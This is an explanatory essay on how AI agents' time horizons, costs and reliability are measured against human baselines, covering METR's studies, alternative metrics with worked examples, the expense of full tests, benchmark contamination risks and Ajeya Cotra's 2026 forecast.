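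Estimates of the current 80% horizon run from minutes to more than a day. Naam converts scores on Epoch AI's index into METR's scale and gets 26.7 hours for the best models at the start of September, which would pass. But Naam also calculates that this is 133 times the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 177 times the horizon in Google's, which makes those horizons about 12 and nine minutes. Faisal reports a 50% horizon of a working week for GPT-6 Astra. If its 80% horizon is one-fourteenth as long, as it was for Claude Opus 4.6, it is a little under three hours.

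So the sceptic's "few minutes" is still roughly right for reliable work on the tasks that staff at two leading AI companies give to agents. The comparison may understate what the agents can do, since staff can ask for things that are vague or impossible, an objection Naam also discusses. If nobody could do 15% of the requests, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall.

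The internal results look much better if a lower success rate is acceptable. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours. Together with the 12-minute figure, this suggests a 50% horizon of around two hours.

The kind of work matters as much as its length. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) also reports that OpenAI's agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running finished models. At these rates, agents would succeed at 68% of a company's requests if four-fifths were training-run checks and one-fifth were inference coding, but only 36% if the proportions were reversed. Testers therefore have to keep the mix of tasks fixed, as well as the threshold.

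A claim about long tasks also means little without a success rate. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that OpenAI had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent could meet that definition and still fail most three-day tasks, so the announcement is consistent with the 46% success rate reported two months later.

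An agent's time horizon can vary greatly with the success rate chosen. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026, agents will have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but a 90% horizon of hours or days on the same tasks.

### Still improving in the second half of the week

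Nobody has yet run the returns test, and the nearest studies each lack part of it. The programming contest followed people for two weeks but agents for only one day. METR ran agents on the NanoGPT speedrun for five days but estimated the human side from interviews and old records. EdgeBench has detailed curves only for agents.

A proper test would give people and models the same problem and follow everyone who started, because picking out the best finishers makes people seem to improve more. It would also use a problem with no known best score, so that neither side's scores level off merely because they are close to the maximum. The best agents on NanoGPT would probably have failed this test, because they had nearly stopped improving after two or three thousand dollars, while the human hours needed for each 1% improvement stayed fairly steady.

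METR's *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which people catch up with an agent, is another way to tell that the limit has been passed. It exists only while agents' returns fall off faster than people's. METR (2026) expects this to stop being true at some point, after which the horizon will be undefined. If that happened across all of frontier AI research, METR adds, the research would count as automated under many definitions, including those in several companies' safety policies.

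### A level share of the human cost

The cost test has to include the agent's failed attempts and the time people spend checking its work. The closest measurement is Redwood Research's analysis of METR's runs. The typical successful run cost about 3% of what a human would cost, and that share didn't rise as horizons grew from minutes to hours. The analysis leaves out most of the cost of failure, and its horizons stop well short of a week. Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench counts failures, but nobody has timed people on its tasks.

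Data on companies' total spending can't fill this gap. OpenAI tracks its agent use relative to human labour costs in a November follow-up, also called *Research acceleration* (2026). That ratio rises whenever staff give agents more to do, even if no task has become more expensive.

According to Udinmwen, the heaviest users of coding agents spend up to $23,000 a day. If agents cost 3% of what a person would charge for the same work, that would buy about $767,000 worth of human work, or 800 eight-hour days from an engineer at $120 an hour. One researcher is unlikely to get that much useful work from agents in a day. More likely, much of the money goes on failures or on jobs that nobody would have paid a person to do.

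### Passing tests and passing review

For the judgment test, experts should score work by people and agents without knowing which is which. Experts also reject some work by people, so the agent should only have to match the acceptance rate for people's work.

METR has begun to compare automatic scoring with human review in software. In a March 2026 study summarised in METR's *Notes*, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' repairs that passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified. If the same share applied to three-day tasks, an agent that passed 80% of them by automatic scoring would produce acceptable work only about 40% of the time. It would pass the reliability test as most benchmarks measure it, but fail even a 50% threshold with human reviewers. Work without automatic tests, such as METR's judgment tasks, has no measured horizon to compare.

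### Two agents and four metrics

These tests use different measures of ability, and the choice of measure can reverse a ranking. In a July 2026 survey for METR, Tom Cunningham reviewed the possible measures. Nearly all of them summarise two curves, one for an agent and one for a person, which show the score reached at each level of spending. The scores below are invented.

| Spending | Agent A | Agent B | Person |
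|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 30 | 10 | 0.1 |
| $100 | 40 | 20 | 1 |
| $1,000 | 44 | 40 | 10 |
| $10,000 | 45 | 80 | 100 |

Four common metrics, one of them applied at two different scores, give these results:

| Metric | Agent A | Agent B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at a fixed budget of $100 | 40 | 20 | A |
| Score at the plateau | about 45 | 80 and still rising | B |
| Returns to spending (elasticity from $1,000 to $10,000) | 0.01 | 0.30 | B |
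| Human cost ÷ agent cost, for 40 points | 40 | 4 | A |
| Human cost ÷ agent cost, for 80 points | out of reach | 0.8 | B |

Most benchmarks report the *score at a fixed budget*, which works well if scores level off at a low budget. Here, a tester who stopped at $100 would conclude that B is half as good as A and miss that B can reach 80 with more spending.

*Score at the plateau* avoids that mistake but doesn't account for cost. Agent B's 80 points cost $10,000, while a person would have reached the same score for $8,000. Some agents' scores also don't level off within any budget a tester can afford, so the metric has no definite value for them. METR's time horizons are mostly this kind of metric, because Kwa and colleagues set token limits high enough for success rates to stop rising.

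*Returns to spending* come closest to the sceptic's second statement, but they don't measure how good the agent is. An agent whose score rises from one point to two when its budget doubles has an elasticity of 1 but is still useless.

Elasticity also depends on the scale used to measure success. Going from 90% to 99% success raises the rate by only a tenth but removes nine in ten failures. For work where reliability matters, METR suggests converting a success rate *p* into −log₁₀(1 − *p*), which is 1 at 90%, 2 at 99% and 3 at 99.9%. On that scale, an agent near 100% success can still show large returns.

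*Human-relative cost* is what a person would charge for a given score divided by what the agent costs, so it's the inverse of the share in the cost test. Its weakness is that it depends on the score chosen. Agent A looks cheap at 40 points but can't do the job at 80. A single ratio describes an agent at every score only if the agent's curve has the same shape as the person's and is cheaper throughout. A study testing whether long work stays affordable would have to report the ratio at several scores, including some that the agent reaches only with difficulty.

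### Why nobody has run the full tests

Paying people is the most obvious obstacle. Suppose METR wanted three successful human times for each of 30 week-long tasks. People failed about half of their attempts at METR's longer tasks, so METR would need about six attempts per task. If the people who failed also used the whole week, the attempts would take 7,200 hours, nearly three times all the human work in the original study. At $150 an hour, that work would cost $1.08 million.

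Finding people who will work without AI is also getting harder. According to METR's *研究*, the Chinese version of its research page, wider AI use affected who took part in its second study of programmers' productivity, and METR had to redesign the study. If the people being timed use agents themselves, the human curve rises with every new model.

Testing the agents could cost just as much. On Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, which allowed three hours per task, GPT-6 Astra spent an average of $664 on each task it failed. At that rate, a 40-hour run would cost about $8,900, and METR's usual six runs on each of 30 tasks would cost up to $1.6 million for one model. These estimates use list prices, so the real bill would be lower.

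Testers who can't afford this have to stop early, and if the curve is still rising when they stop, it gives only a lower limit on the agent's ability. They also can't safely estimate the rest of the curve from shorter tests, because people plan differently for a day than for a week, and agents may too. Ideally, people and agents would both know their budget at the start, but METR considers it unclear how much difference this makes in practice.

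Testers are also tempted to reuse expensive tasks, which gives developers time to train on similar ones. *How to game the METR plot* notes that METR's original collection had only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025, and that their topics were public. If a model solves seven of the 14, training on related problems, even by accident, might let it solve three more and raise its success rate from 50% to 71%. Results on the NanoGPT speedrun could be inflated in the same way, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed whether it trains models on that task.

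A few months without a new high point on METR's chart may only mean that nobody has tested the best model. METR has limited capacity and warns readers against treating the chart as a complete record of the most capable models. It has listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models for which it had no time horizon.

### When the human yardstick stops working

Some measures break down just as agents become good enough to pass. One of them compares an agent's reliability with people's and asks at what task length people become more reliable. Suppose the logarithm of the odds of success falls by *b* with each doubling of task length, starting from *a* for a one-minute task, with separate values for agents (A) and humans (H). If the agent starts higher but falls faster, the two lines cross at a length, in minutes, of:

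*t* = 2^((*a*_A − *a*_H) / (*b*_A − *b*_H))

If the agent starts with a lead of 2 and the slopes differ by 0.2, people overtake it at 1,024 minutes, or about 17 hours. With a difference of 0.1, they overtake it at about two years, and with 0.05, at about two million years. If the slopes are equal, people never overtake the agent.

*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* discusses a real case of this. The figure in its title is about 844,000 years, though no one thinks Claude can do a job that long. The number is so large because the model's success rate no longer fell noticeably faster than people's as tasks got longer. The discussion says this had basically happened with Claude Opus 4.5. Ord used a different curve and did not find that model becoming more human-like. A small change in the estimated slopes can therefore turn a horizon of hours into one of hundreds of thousands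 of years.

Human-relative cost is still useful when agents beat people at every budget, because it can show that an agent is, say, forty times cheaper than a person. METR also suggests dropping the comparison with people at that stage and reporting returns directly, for example as the dollars an agent needs for each 1% improvement. The sceptic's claim about people would be settled for a task where agents always win, but buyers would still want to know when to stop spending more on it.

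### Cotra's forecast

Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026 is a useful case for anyone predicting a ceiling. In January, the longest measured 50% horizon was about five hours. Extending the 2019–2025 trend gave Cotra somewhat less than 20 hours for December. Growth might have sped up recently, so Cotra raised the median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40.

Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. One more doubling in the remaining ten months would have been enough to reach the forecast, which Cotra called much too conservative in March. Cotra didn't take the 12-hour figure literally and gave more weight to the number of individual long tasks the model had solved.

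Cotra also pointed to agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler, and had ported a large game to a new platform. These jobs would take people weeks or months. Cotra thought agents already had a horizon of more than 100 hours on work with such exact specifications, and guessed they would pass 100 hours on METR's looser tasks by December. A March entry in METR's *Notes* describes a two-hour exercise in which METR's researchers role-played working with AIs that had a horizon of about 200 hours.

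Most of the gap between these forecasts comes from small differences in growth rate. Starting from five hours, doubling every 5.3 months gives 24 hours after a year, doubling every four months gives 40, and doubling every 2.8 months gives 100.

If the working week reported in November is right, the outcome matched Cotra's 80th percentile from January. It was 0.7 doublings from the January median and 1.3 from the March guess, so the March revision may well have been too high, though the new task collection makes the comparison uncertain. Cotra's forecasts for 2025 had also been too high on nearly every benchmark, so forecasters shouldn't conclude that they should always guess higher.

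A weaker claim from March held up better. Cotra thought it was no longer very plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks by December. Someone who predicted in January that agents would hit a ceiling at tasks of one working day would have been predicting exactly that failure. For the prediction to come true, growth would have had to slow sharply within months, and nothing in the data at the time pointed to a slowdown.

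A forecast of a ceiling is more useful if it gives a cause and a date. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, caused by reinforcement learning's growing share of compute spending. The growth reported in November counts against a slowdown in 2026 but doesn't rule one out in 2027.

A chart can also flatten because its tasks have become too easy, which can look just like models no longer improving. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, warned in April that METR's chart might soon be obsolete, a month before METR itself warned about its longest measurements. To test a predicted ceiling of one month, researchers would need tasks that take people well over a month, and reliable measurements of those times.
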